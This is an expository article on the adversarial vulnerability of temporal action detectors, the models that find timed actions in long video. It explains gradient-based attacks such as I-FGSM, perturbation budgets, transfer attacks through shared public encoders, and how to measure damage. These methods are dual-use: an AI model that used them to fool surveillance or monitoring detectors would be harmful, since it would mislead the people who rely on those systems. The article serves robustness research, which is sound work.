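# Adversarial vulnerability of temporal action detection in untrimmed video

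## Detecting actions in long video, and what it means to attack a detector

Temporal action detection means finding every action of interest in a long, unedited video and reporting what each one is and when it starts and ends. Many papers call it temporal action localization. *The ActivityNet Large-Scale Activity Recognition Challenge 2018 Summary* (2018) lists video summarization, surveillance, crowd monitoring and elderly care among its uses. The detectors are neural networks, and an attacker can make a neural network's output wrong by changing the pixels of an image or video so slightly that people hardly notice. Researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade in networks that label still images. Few experiments have tested it directly in detectors of actions in long video, so part of the evidence has to come from related tasks, and a number measured on one task cannot be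 assumed to hold for another.

### From a video to a list of timed actions

Take a ten-minute video of an athletics meeting, shot from the stand and never cut. Athletes warm up, officials rake the sand, somebody measures a throw. Scattered through it are two long jumps, a javelin throw and a pole vault. A detector takes the whole file and returns a list like this one, with times in seconds:

| Class | Start | End | Score |
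|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump | 62.4 | 69.8 | 0.91 |
| Javelin throw | 252.0 | 258.6 | 0.84 |
| Long jump | 341.5 | 348.7 | 0.88 |
| Pole vault | 507.3 | 514.5 | 0.79 |
| Javelin throw | 530.2 | 533.0 | 0.12 |

The rows are invented, but they follow a real format. *The THUMOS Challenge on Action Recognition for Videos "in the Wild"* (Idrees, Zamir and colleagues, 2016) describes a public competition that asked entrants for these same entries plus the name of the video, with times to a tenth of a second and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users can discard rows that score below a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove the last row, which is probably a false alarm. Recent papers keep the same form. For example, *Efficient Spatial-Temporal Focal Adapter with SSM for Temporal Action Detection* (Qiu and Yanai, 2026) represents the output as a set of quadruples of start, end, category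 and confidence. The detector must determine the number of rows itself.

The older and easier task is to classify a clip already trimmed to one action, so the network only picks a label. Idrees and colleagues objected that this assumes an outside process that cuts clips precisely around the action, and that no such process exists in ordinary use. Their competition therefore added untrimmed videos, along with background videos that show an action's setting without the action, such as a piano nobody is playing. In detection, a correct interval with the wrong class counts as an error. An attacker on a clip classifier has only one label to change, but in the athletics video an attacker can target four true rows, each with a class, start and end times, and a score, as well as several minutes in which the detector should output nothing.

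Moment retrieval resembles temporal action detection but takes a sentence as well as a video. *UniMD* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares the two: a temporal action detector uses only the video and reports classes from a fixed list, while a retrieval model returns the interval that fits the sentence. The sentence can describe something no fixed list of classes would contain, such as "Climber adjusts his feet for the first time," an example from *Tripping through time* (2019).

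Sports researchers often need only the moment an event happens, not its start and end. *SoccerNet* (Giancola, Amine and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task, called action spotting, with 500 complete soccer games. Each event has a single timestamp, such as the moment the ball crosses the line for a goal. *Action Spotting and Precise Event Detection in Sports* (Xu, Agrahari Baniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version, precise event spotting, which tolerates an error of only a few frames. It contrasts the interval of a whole tennis serve with the one frame in which a table tennis player touches the ball. An attack on a spotting model could show that timestamps move, but not what happens to the length of an action, because the model outputs only timestamps.

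### The datasets

THUMOS14 is the usual test bed. *P2P-Former* (2026) reports that its detection part has 413 untrimmed sports videos in 20 classes, 200 for training and 213 for testing. *MambaTAD* (2025) reports 3,007 actions in the training videos and 3,358 in the test videos, which is nearly sixteen per test video. Seven of the classes come from athletics (hammer, javelin, discus, shot put, high jump, long jump and pole vault), so the athletics video above is close to what the detectors process, though it is on the long side because the annotators rejected videos longer than ten minutes. Background fills 71% of the frames, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

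Idrees and colleagues picked the 20 classes by hand from a list of 101. They wanted short actions with clear limits because people disagree about where an action begins. Even so, they still had one person annotate everything in two passes and another verify it. An attack has to shift a boundary by more than annotators would disagree for the change to be a meaningful error. If it moves a start time by only a few tenths of a second, the result may be one that a second careful annotator would have given.

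ActivityNet-1.3 is much larger and sparser than THUMOS14. It has 19,994 videos by Qiu and Yanai's count and 200 classes of everyday activity, such as walking the dog or vacuuming a floor. The 2018 challenge summary gives a total of more than 648 hours, or about two minutes per video on average. *P2P-Former* reports 1.6 actions per video, with about 36% of the frames background or ambiguous. A detector on ActivityNet-1.3 mostly has to place one long interval accurately, rather than find many short ones as on THUMOS14.

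To build Charades, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *Hollywood in Homes*, paid 267 people to film themselves acting out short household scripts. The dataset has 9,848 videos of about 30 seconds, with 66,500 marked intervals in 157 classes. The average video has 6.8 intervals and the average interval lasts 12.8 seconds, so the labelled time adds up to nearly three times the running time. The actions overlap, as when someone holds a cup while sitting down and watching television. Little of a video need be empty, so "untrimmed" describes Charades only loosely, and the dataset tests whether a detector can distinguish overlapping actions.

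### Perturbations and how to compute one

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker computes to make a model's output wrong. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that image classifiers get inputs perturbed this way wrong far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

To keep the change small, researchers fix a perturbation budget, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines as the maximum allowable change to an input. They usually measure the change by the largest shift in any single colour value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 means that no value may move more than 8 levels up or down. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, used this budget against temporal action detectors.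 Eight levels is a small change to one pixel, but a detector like Qiu and Yanai's takes 768 frames of 224 by 224 pixels as input, about 116 million colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in the most harmful direction.

Finding that direction takes a gradient. The standard procedure is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the "basic iterative method", and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats the two names as equivalent. In the form that Lu and colleagues use, one step is

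$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\left\{\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta_t} L(f(x), f(x+\delta_t))\right)\right\}$$

Here $x$ is the clean video, $f$ is the model, and $\delta_t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps, with one number for every colour value in the video. The loss $L$ measures how far the output on the perturbed video is from the output on the clean one. The gradient $\nabla_{\delta_t} L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases, and the sign function reduces each rate to +1, −1 or 0. The step size $\alpha$ sets how many levels each value moves per step, and $\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}$ limits each entry of the perturbation to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget.

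Suppose a red value in the clean video of the javelin throw is 120. Lu and colleagues' settings for detection are a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and four steps. If the first two steps raise the value to 124 and the gradient is then +0.003, the third step adds 2 because the gradient's sign is positive. The value becomes 126, and the total perturbation of 6 is within the budget. A neighbouring value with a gradient of −0.4 also changes by only 2 in that step, downwards, although its gradient is more than a hundred times as large in magnitude. After the fourth step, the red value can be at most 128. A fifth step could raise it to 130, but clipping would return it to 128. Kurakin and colleagues also clip values to the range from 0 to 255, so that the result remains a valid image.

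Every step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, which takes a lot of computation on long video, and Lu and colleagues say this is why they stop at four steps. The original method for still images, with a step size of 1 and a budget of 8, would take ten. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that a closely related method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random perturbation. The random start helps when the loss compares the perturbed output with the clean one, because without a perturbation the two outputs are identical and the gradient gives no direction.

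*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) proposed the momentum variant, MI-FGSM, which takes the sign of a decaying sum of all the gradients so far. This keeps the direction steadier from step to step and makes the result depend less on the quirks of one model.

### What the attacker knows

The formula uses the gradient of $f$, which only someone with the model can compute. This is the white-box case, in which the attacker knows the architecture and weights of the model under attack. White-box attacks give the best estimate of the worst damage an attacker could do, but few operators of a camera network would share their detector.

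In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and then feeds the perturbed video to the victim. Dong and colleagues explain that this can work because different networks trained on similar data learn similar decision boundaries around a given input. Transfer attacks are less effective than white-box attacks, and I-FGSM transfers especially poorly because its many greedy steps fit the surrogate too closely. In Dong and colleagues' tests on still images, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the surrogate, the classifier Inception v3, every time. Against another classifier, Inception v4, I-FGSM succeeded on 22.8% of images and MI-FGSM on 48.8%.

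The advantage of momentum is much smaller in the one direct comparison on temporal action detectors. Lu and colleagues computed I-FGSM and its momentum version, MI-FGSM, on a public video encoder, a pretrained network that turns frames into features. They measured four detectors by mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score. On THUMOS14, the average fell from about 50 to 10.98 with I-FGSM and to 9.93 with MI-FGSM. On Charades, I-FGSM did slightly more damage. One plausible reason is that the detectors were built on the same family of encoder as the surrogate, so there was less difference between the models for momentum to overcome.

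A query-based attack needs no surrogate. The attacker sends an input to the victim, records the output, changes the input and tries again; *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) counts each such round as one query. The attacker can also use these outputs to train a surrogate, but Dong and colleagues thought this impractical for large image datasets because it takes many queries and needs full confidence scores. Long video makes it harder still, since every query means processing minutes of footage. The survey and most later work call both query-based and transfer attacks "black-box", although the attacker needs very different access for each.

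Accidental damage to video is a separate problem. Zeng, Chen and colleagues studied corruptions of this kind: black frames, motion blur, overexposure, objects passing in front of the lens, and data packets lost in transmission. A corruption is not optimised against any model, and it is not limited by the perturbation budget. A black frame may change a pixel by 255 levels and leave the next frame untouched, while an adversarial perturbation typically makes tiny changes everywhere. A detector can therefore withstand one kind of damage and fail under the other. The study does resemble an attack in one respect, because Zeng, Chen and colleagues put the corrupted frames at the centre of each action, where damage did the most harm, and an attacker would also choose the worst place.

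### How a detector can fail

A successful attack on the athletics video may remove the javelin throw at 252.0 seconds from the list or lower its score from 0.84 to 0.05. For a user with a cut-off of 0.5, either result is a missed action.

The attack may instead add a false detection to the list. For example, the detector may report a javelin throw with a score of 0.8 when an athlete jogs down the runway without throwing. Most of the video is background, so there are far more places to add a false action than to hide a real one. Idrees and colleagues accept at most one detection per annotated action, so a second report of the same throw also counts as false. If the attack changes the label of the long jump at 62.4 seconds to pole vault, the list both lacks a true action and contains a false one.

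An attack can also leave the row with the right class and a high score but the wrong times. For example, the throw might now be reported from 255.3 to 261.9 seconds, late by half its length. The true and reported intervals then share 3.3 of the 9.9 seconds they cover together, a temporal IoU (tIoU) of one third. Whether the row still counts as correct depends on the benchmark's tIoU threshold. The error would hardly matter to a viewer looking for highlights, but it would give a coach timing the run-up a useless number. A trimmed-clip classifier cannot fail in this way because it reports no times, so experiments on such classifiers do not test for shifted boundaries.

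The attacker can aim for one of these failures by choosing the loss. A loss on class scores pushes the detector towards missed and false actions, and a loss on predicted start and end times pushes it towards shifted boundaries. The loss in the formula above, a plain distance between outputs or features, does not target any particular failure. Mean average precision can fall in all of these cases, so a low score after an attack could mean either that the detector missed the javelin throw or that it got its start and end times wrong.

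## How a detector turns frames into timed actions, and where a perturbation travels

At 30 frames a second, the ten-minute athletics video has 18,000 frames, which the detector turns into a list of a few rows. *OpenTAD* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 16 published detectors in one codebase and fitted them all to the same sequence of stages. An attacker can change only the pixels that enter the first stage, so any effect on the list has to pass through the stages that follow.

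### The stages

The encoder first turns $T$ frames of $H \times W$ pixels, with three colour values per pixel, into $T'$ feature vectors of $D$ numbers each. If it works on 16-frame snippets and a new snippet starts every 4 frames, the athletics video yields 4,497 overlapping snippets, each of which becomes one vector. This spacing is realistic. *ActionFormer* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2022) reports 2,304 time steps in five minutes of THUMOS14 video, or about one step every four frames. The speed tests in *TriDet* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) use vectors of 2,048 numbers. All later stages work on the vectors, not the pixels.

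A snippet lasts about half a second and a javelin throw several seconds, so the next component, the neck, combines vectors across time. It turns $T' \times D$ numbers into $T'' \times D'$. Many necks output a feature pyramid, a set of sequences, each half as long as the one before. Short actions show up best in the long, fine sequences and long actions in the short, coarse ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the pyramid from ActionFormer, its average mAP on THUMOS14, taken over tIoU thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, fell from 66.8% to 47.6%.

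The dense head then makes a prediction at every time step. *OpenTAD* gives its output as $T'' \times (2A + CA + X)$, where $C$ is the number of classes, $A$ the number of preset candidate intervals per step and $X$ any extra outputs. ActionFormer has no preset intervals, which is equivalent to $A = 1$. With the 20 classes of THUMOS14, each step yields 20 class scores and two distances, one back to the start of the action and one forward to its end. At 255.0 seconds in the athletics video, the head might give javelin throw a score of 0.84 and put the start 3.0 seconds back and the end 3.6 seconds ahead, so the candidate runs from 252.0 to 258.6 seconds. Neighbouring steps produce their own candidates for the same throw.

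Some detectors treat these candidates as proposals and refine them. For each of $N$ proposals, they take $K$ time steps of features from inside the interval, and a second head turns these $N \times K \times D'$ numbers into $N \times (2 + C + X')$ corrected times and scores. In *OpenTAD*'s tests on THUMOS14, adding this stage to ActionFormer raised average mAP from 67.9% to 68.6%, and removing it from an older detector, VSGN, lowered average mAP by 2.7 points. Refinement offers little protection against an attack, because the second head uses the same features as the first and cannot recover the throw if no proposal covers it.

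By this point there are typically thousands of candidates, most of them near-duplicates. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate whose tIoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with those that remain. A variant, Soft-NMS, lowers the scores of overlapping candidates instead of deleting them.

### Snippets or the whole sequence

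With snippet encoding, a frame can affect only the vectors of the snippets that contain it. Frame encoding instead treats the whole sequence as one clip, averaging over the picture area and keeping the time axis, so a frame could in principle affect every vector. In practice, its reach is more limited. *End-to-End Temporal Action Detection with 1B Parameters Across 1000 Frames* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that attention-based encoders such as VideoMAE still process the sequence in shorter chunks because attention across all frames would be too computationally demanding.

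They compared the two methods on THUMOS14 with a small VideoMAE and 768 time steps. With a frozen encoder, frame encoding scored 59.35% and snippet encoding 57.68%. With a trained encoder, snippet encoding scored higher, 68.46% against 67.15%, but it needed 24.6 GB of memory, compared with 2.8 GB for frame encoding. Snippets need more memory because they overlap, so 768 snippets of 16 frames make 12,288 frames to process. Snippet encoding therefore suits feature-based detectors, which can run the encoder once and store its output, while frame encoding suits end-to-end training.

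### Frozen encoders

ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFADet are feature-based. For their main THUMOS14 results, all three use I3D, an encoder pretrained to classify short clips from the Kinetics dataset. ActionFormer takes I3D features from both the colour frames and optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. Since the flow is computed from the same pixels, a perturbation can reach the detector through both sets of features.

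The three differ in what follows the encoder. ActionFormer's neck uses self-attention, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors around it, giving more weight to similar ones. Zhang and colleagues limit the attention to a window of 19 steps, which scored the same 66.8% as attention over the full sequence.

Shi and colleagues replaced attention with convolutions, which combine neighbouring steps with fixed weights, and multiplied one branch by a term computed from the average vector of the whole sequence. TriDet also locates boundaries differently. For a time step near the middle of an action, it spreads a probability $P_b$ over the step itself ($b = 0$) and the $B$ steps before it, which the paper calls bins, and takes the expected distance to the start:

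$$d_{\text{start}} = \sum_{b=0}^{B} b \, P_b$$

The detector predicts the end the same way, measuring the distance forward in time. Because the distance is an average, an attack can move it without crossing a threshold. If a perturbation shifts a tenth of the probability from bin 3 to bin 8, the expected distance grows by half a bin. On the fourth level of the pyramid, where one bin spans eight of the original time steps, this moves the reported start about half a second earlier. TriDet reached an average mAP of 69.3% on THUMOS14.

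The detector DyFADet (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adjusts its convolution weights to each input. A small module computes a mask from the input, and the mask determines which neighbouring steps count and how much. An attack could therefore change both the vectors and the way the detector combines them. The design alone does not show whether this makes DyFADet easier or harder to fool, and the paper's experiments measure accuracy and speed, not robustness to attack. The detector scored 69.2% with I3D and 70.5% with VideoMAEv2-g, a newer encoder with about a billion parameters.

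### Adapted encoders and the detectors of 2026

Liu, Zhang and colleagues wanted an encoder that learns from the detection task without retraining all of it. Their detector, AdaTAD, keeps the pretrained weights frozen and inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, between the encoder's layers. Each adapter compresses the features to a quarter of their width, mixes each time step with its two neighbours, expands the result to full width and adds it to the original features. The last layer of every adapter starts at zero, so before training the encoder behaves exactly like the public one. The adapters add 4.7% to the encoder's parameter count. With VideoMAE-L, an encoder of 304 million parameters, AdaTAD scored 73.5%, against 66.5% for the same encoder with stored features.

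*Exploring High-Order Self-Similarity for Video Understanding* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) added a module called MOSS to AdaTAD. MOSS compares each image patch with the patches around it in nearby frames, which brings out motion. It then compares the resulting patterns with one another, which groups patches that move alike. MOSS raised the score with VideoMAE-L from 73.5% to 74.1%. Qiu and Yanai's adapter detector, ESTF-SSM, reached 75.3%.

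*Masked Diffusion Vision-Language Models for Temporal Action Localization* (Wang, Zhang and Tu, 2026) introduces MDVLM-TAL, which drops the dense head. A frozen image encoder, SigLIP, processes 100 evenly spaced frames and passes its output to a language model with 8 billion parameters. The language model writes the actions as text, using 100 special tokens for points in time. It starts from a fully masked answer and fills it in over 64 steps, starting with the highest-confidence predictions, and usually fills in the times late in the process.

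| Detector | Encoder | Encoder training | Average mAP, THUMOS14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer (2022) | I3D | none | 66.8% |
| TriDet (2023) | I3D | none | 69.3% |
| DyFADet (2024) | VideoMAEv2-g | none | 70.5% |
| AdaTAD (2023) | VideoMAE-L | adapters | 73.5% |
| AdaTAD (2023), 1,536 larger frames | VideoMAEv2-g | adapters | 76.9% |
| AdaTAD with MOSS (2026) | VideoMAE-L | adapters and MOSS | 74.1% |
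| ESTF-SSM (2026) | VideoMAEv2 | adapters | 75.3% |
| MDVLM-TAL (2026) | SigLIP | none | 72.7% |

Gaps of a point or two between papers mean little, since reported scores for the same model can differ by more than that. Qiu and Yanai list AdaTAD with VideoMAEv2 at 72.1%, while the original paper reports 74.8%. In a ten-minute video, MDVLM-TAL's time tokens lie about six seconds apart, and no pair of them would overlap the javelin throw with a tIoU above 0.55. Its reported 60.1% at a tIoU of 0.7 is therefore hard to reconcile with processing whole videos of that length, although most THUMOS14 videos are shorter.

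### One changed frame

An adversarial perturbation usually alters every frame, but its paths through the detector are easier to follow from a single frame. For example, frame 7,650, at 255.0 seconds, is in the middle of the javelin throw. With 16-frame snippets starting every 4 frames, it falls into the snippets that start at frames 7,636, 7,640, 7,644 and 7,648, so altering it changes four neighbouring vectors. The attacker has only one set of pixel changes for the frame, which must be effective in all four snippets even though the frame's position differs in each.

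In ActionFormer, the first attention layer then mixes each step with the nine steps on either side, so about 22 steps, or some three seconds of video, now differ from the clean version. Higher in the pyramid, where one step stands for 16 original steps, the same 19-step window spans 304 original steps, or about 40 seconds, so a single layer can carry the change nearly 20 seconds in either direction.

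TriDet has a route with no such limit, because the average vector enters the calculation at every step. Perturbing one frame barely changes this average, since it affects only four of the 2,304 vectors in a sequence, or less than 0.2%. A perturbation of the whole video that pushed all the vectors in the same direction would shift the average as far as it shifted the vectors themselves. In *MambaTAD*, whose neck scans the sequence forwards and backwards, every output step is likewise a weighted sum of all input steps. The weights tend to shrink with distance, which the paper describes as a flaw and tries to correct. A detector that keeps more context from distant steps can also let perturbations at those steps affect its output more.

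In MDVLM-TAL, the changed frame would probably have no effect, because the detector uses only 100 of the 18,000 frames. An attacker who altered only a few frames would have to know which ones it uses. But if the changed frame is among the 100, it can influence every word and time in the answer.

These routes show where a change can travel, but not how much of it gets through. Some frames matter more than others. In training ActionFormer, Zhang and colleagues count only the time steps near the centre of an action as positive examples, and the model's scores peak there. This may partly explain why damaged frames did the most harm at the centre of an action in the corruption study by Zeng, Chen and colleagues.

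### A small change in score

The removal of duplicates can turn a slight change into a large one. Suppose two candidates for the javelin throw remain:

| Candidate | Start | End | Clean score | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 252.0 | 258.6 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| B | 253.8 | 260.4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A and B share 4.8 of the 8.4 seconds they cover together, a tIoU of 0.57. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 therefore keeps only the higher-scoring one, which is A on the clean video and B after the attack. The perturbation moves the reported start by 1.8 seconds by changing one score by 0.03, without changing any predicted time. If A matches the true interval exactly, B still counts as correct at a tIoU threshold of 0.5 but as an error at 0.6.

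Soft-NMS would lower A's score instead of deleting A. Its linear form multiplies the lower score by one minus the overlap, which leaves A with 0.35. A user with a cut-off of 0.5 would still see only B. The choice between A and B has no gradient of its own, so an attacker has to influence it through the scores and times it depends on.

### Why the gradient takes so much memory

Computing the gradient for an attack requires working backwards through the network, using the values each layer produced in the forward pass. Ordinary detection can discard those values once the next layer has used them, but a gradient computation has to store them for all layers and all frames, or recompute them.

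Liu, Zhang and colleagues needed 3.8 GB of memory to train their smallest VideoMAE on 768 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and 11.6 GB for 3,072 frames, or about 3.4 MB for each extra frame. Training VideoMAEv2-g with adapters in every layer on 1,536 frames of the same size took more memory than an 80 GB graphics card has. They were already saving memory by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest.

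An attacker does not have to update any weights, but must carry the gradient further than training does, all the way back to the pixels. In a lighter version of AdaTAD, the adapters sit beside the encoder, so the training gradient never enters it, and memory for 768 frames of 160 by 160 pixels drops from 29.9 to 22.8 GB. An attacker does not get this saving, because the gradient must pass through the encoder to reach the pixels. Training a feature-based detector never involves the encoder, so a white-box attack on the whole chain has to reconnect the two. In TriDet, Shi and colleagues block the gradient in front of two of the boundary branches to stabilise training, so an attacker who reuses the code unchanged may get a gradient that ignores those branches.

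Snippet encoding lets the attacker avoid the memory limit. Each snippet's vector depends only on that snippet, so the attacker can first compute the gradient with respect to the vectors and then backpropagate through the encoder one snippet at a time. This saves memory but takes longer, since each step of the attack on the athletics video would require 4,497 backward passes through the encoder.

### Why the design is exposed

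Accuracy depends more on the encoder than on anything after it. In *OpenTAD*'s tests on THUMOS14, ActionFormer scored from 47.6% to 72.4% depending on the encoder. With different necks, it scored between 67.5% and 68.4%, except for one plain convolutional design that did badly. Developers therefore have good reason to pick the same few public encoders. Of the nine detectors in Qiu and Yanai's THUMOS14 comparison, six use InternVideo2 and three use VideoMAEv2. An attacker who knows nothing about a detector still has a fair chance of guessing its encoder. Lu and colleagues tested this weakness directly on temporal action detectors, using an attack computed on a public encoder alone.

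The encoder's pretraining is a likely but unproven weakness. Encoders learn from short clips, either by classifying them or by self-supervised training without labels, and neither task rewards features that stay the same under adversarial changes to the pixels. Measuring how much this matters would require testing the same detector with an ordinary encoder and with one trained against attacks. The papers that introduced these detectors do not make that comparison, and results on clips cannot replace it, since even ordinary accuracy transfers poorly from clips to detection. The encoder MViTv2-L beats SlowFast-R101 on Kinetics clips by 85.4% to 78.7%, but with ActionFormer on THUMOS14 it scores 47.6% to SlowFast-R101's 63.0%.

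Finally, the head does not check its input. It learns from clean features and outputs scores and times for any vectors it receives, even ones very unlike the training data. This follows from the architecture, but the result of Lu and colleagues doesn't show how much of the damage it accounts for, because the encoder and the head failed together. Retraining only the head on perturbed features would help to separate the two. The closest experiment in *OpenTAD* is a training run that randomly blanks out feature channels. Combined with longer training, this added 0.2 points on clean video. Random gaps are also much milder than features an attacker has chosen.

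## How attack success is measured on time intervals

A perturbation that survives the encoder and the head changes the list of detected actions. To compare attacks, researchers need to measure how much worse the new list is than the original. They can count wrong labels for a clip classifier, but the measurement for a temporal action detector depends on how much timing error they tolerate and how they weigh missed actions against false detections.

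### Attack success rate

The usual measure for classifiers is the attack success rate. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines it as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. Lu and colleagues count only answers that were correct before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clips correctly, and an attack makes 60 of those 80 wrong and leaves the other 20 clips wrong. By Lu and colleagues' definition, the success rate is 75%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 80%, because it would include the 20 clips that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

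Both versions assume one answer per video. The athletics video has four true actions, and an attack might hide the javelin throw, leave the other three alone and add a false pole vault. Counting each true action as a separate case gives a success rate of one in four, but this ignores the false pole vault, because there was no correct answer there to overturn. If an attack also shifts the boundaries of a long jump by two seconds but leaves its label unchanged, somebody has to decide whether the shift is enough to make it wrong.

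### Overlap and matching

Temporal IoU puts a number on the size of the shift. *OphBiWSSD* (2026), which detects the stages of eye operations in video, uses the standard definition, the overlap of two intervals divided by their union. For a detection from $s_p$ to $e_p$ and a true action from $s_g$ to $e_g$ that share $o$ seconds, this is

$$\mathrm{tIoU} = \frac{o}{(e_p - s_p) + (e_g - s_g) - o}, \qquad o = \max\left(0,\ \min(e_p, e_g) - \max(s_p, s_g)\right)$$

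If a true action runs from 10 to 20 seconds and an attack shifts its detection to 12–22 seconds, the two intervals share 8 seconds and together cover 12. The tIoU is therefore 8/12, or 0.67. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, even though its class is right.

If an action lasts $L$ seconds and its detection moves by $s$ seconds without changing length, the tIoU is $(L - s)/(L + s)$. A threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of up to a third of the action's length, and a threshold of 0.7 allows about 18%. At 0.5, an attacker could move the detection of a one-minute action by 20 seconds and it would still count as correct, but a shift of 0.4 seconds would make the detection of a one-second action an error. *Deep Learning for Sports Video Event Detection* (2025) argues that such scoring may be too strict for fast or ambiguous actions, such as passes in soccer.

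The detection at 12 to 22 seconds fits the true interval about as well as one person's annotation fits another's. In *Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors*, Alwassel, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2018) had 168 online workers mark the actions in ActivityNet again, with three new annotations for each action. The agreement score, based on the median tIoU between pairs of annotations, was 64.1%.

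After computing the overlaps, the evaluator matches detections to true actions. Alwassel and colleagues define a detection as a true positive if it has the right class, reaches the tIoU threshold with a true action and has the highest score of all detections that meet these two conditions for that action. Every other detection is a false positive.

### Average precision

Average precision (AP) combines misses and false alarms into one number per class. The evaluator sorts all detections of a class by score and works down the list. At each detection, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true actions found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual interpolated version replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that or any higher recall level.

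The athletics video has two long jumps, which the detector reports with scores of 0.91 and 0.88. If both are correct and there are no other detections of that class, AP is 1. Now suppose an attack adds one false long jump:

| Score of the false long jump | Order of the list | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | false, true, true | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | true, false, true | 0.83 |
| 0.30 | true, true, false | 1.00 |

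In the first row, precision is 1/2 when the first true jump appears and 2/3 when the second does, so the interpolated precision is 2/3 throughout. In the last row, the false detection ranks below both true jumps, so it doesn't lower AP. To lower AP with false actions, an attacker has to give them high scores. Hiding the second long jump would lower AP more than any of these false detections, to 0.5, because recall would stop at one half.

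Mean average precision is the mean of AP over all classes, so one changed label can lower the AP of two classes. If the attack relabels the second long jump as a pole vault and keeps its score of 0.88, the AP for long jump falls to 0.5. The AP for pole vault also falls to 0.5, because the false vault now ranks above the true one, which scores 0.79. One error has a much smaller effect on a real benchmark, since the ranked list for each class covers all test videos, which in THUMOS14 contain about 168 true actions per class.

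AP cannot be converted into an attack success rate, because the same drop in AP can come from different numbers of lost detections. If an attack hides one of two long jumps, the AP for that class halves and half of the correct detections are lost. If it adds a false javelin throw that outranks the only true one, the AP for that class also halves, but no correct detection is lost. Lu and colleagues report mAP for their four detectors and attack success rate for 23 tasks in which a model answers questions about a video. Their attack overturned 42.10% of correct answers on average across the 20 tasks of one benchmark, and the detectors' mAP fell close to zero on THUMOS14. These results do not show whether the question-answering model was harder or easier to fool than the detectors.

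AP also depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack halved the score of every detection in every test video, mAP would not change. But a user with a cut-off of 0.5 would lose all four true actions in the athletics video, because the highest score would be 0.455.

### The choice of thresholds

Most papers average mAP over several tIoU thresholds, but they do not use the same ones. The detection at 12 to 22 seconds shows how much this matters. Suppose it is the only detection in a class with one true action, so that AP is 1 at every threshold it passes and 0 at every threshold it fails:

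| Thresholds | Used by | Score for the same detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 alone | Zeng and colleagues, THUMOS14 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Lu and colleagues, THUMOS14 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Lu and colleagues, Charades | 0.67 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | Zeng and colleagues, ActivityNet | 0.40 |

The last row has steps of 0.05, and the other ranges have steps of 0.1. An attack that moved every detection by a fifth of its length would do no damage by the first measure but remove 60% of the score by the last. An attack that deleted detections would do the same damage by all four. Measuring two attacks at different thresholds can therefore reverse their ranking if one mainly shifts boundaries and the other mainly deletes actions.

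Thresholds can differ even between papers that use the same dataset. *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection* (2024) averages over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 on THUMOS14, which would give the example detection a score of 0.86. Liu and colleagues say detectors have been difficult to compare partly because of differences in thresholds, evaluation code and annotations. *OpenTAD* uses one protocol for all its detectors and reports the mean and spread over five training runs.

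ActionFormer's clean score on THUMOS14 is 66.8% in its original paper, 61.53% in Zeng and colleagues' corruption study, and 50.40% in Lu and colleagues' paper. Thresholds explain only part of this variation. The encoders also differed, and Lu and colleagues tested on 100 randomly selected videos instead of the full test set. Ten-point drops from these baselines are therefore not equivalent.

### Relative robustness

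Zeng and colleagues correct for the baseline by dividing. For a type of damage $c$ at severity $s$, their relative robustness is

$$\gamma^r_{c,s} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M_{\text{clean}}$ is the mAP on clean video and $M_{c,s}$ the mAP on damaged video. They then average over five types of corruption at three severities. A value of 100% means that the damage cost nothing.

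Relative robustness and the raw score can favour different detectors. On damaged video, ActionFormer with I3D features fell from 61.53% to 50.61%, a relative robustness of 82.25%. With VideoMAEv2 features it fell from 73.84% to 58.33%, a relative robustness of 78.99%, but still scored almost eight points higher than the I3D version. The VideoMAEv2 version is therefore the better choice for a camera with a poor connection, although relative robustness is more informative for studying which features resist damage.

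The relative robustness formula works equally well for attacks. In the I-FGSM test by Lu and colleagues, the score fell from about 50 to 10.98, a relative robustness of about 22%. But an attacker can choose the most damaging method, so the lowest value is more informative than the average. In Zeng and colleagues' study, TriDet with VideoMAEv2 features has an average relative robustness of 81%, but 94% for motion blur and only 58% for black frames.

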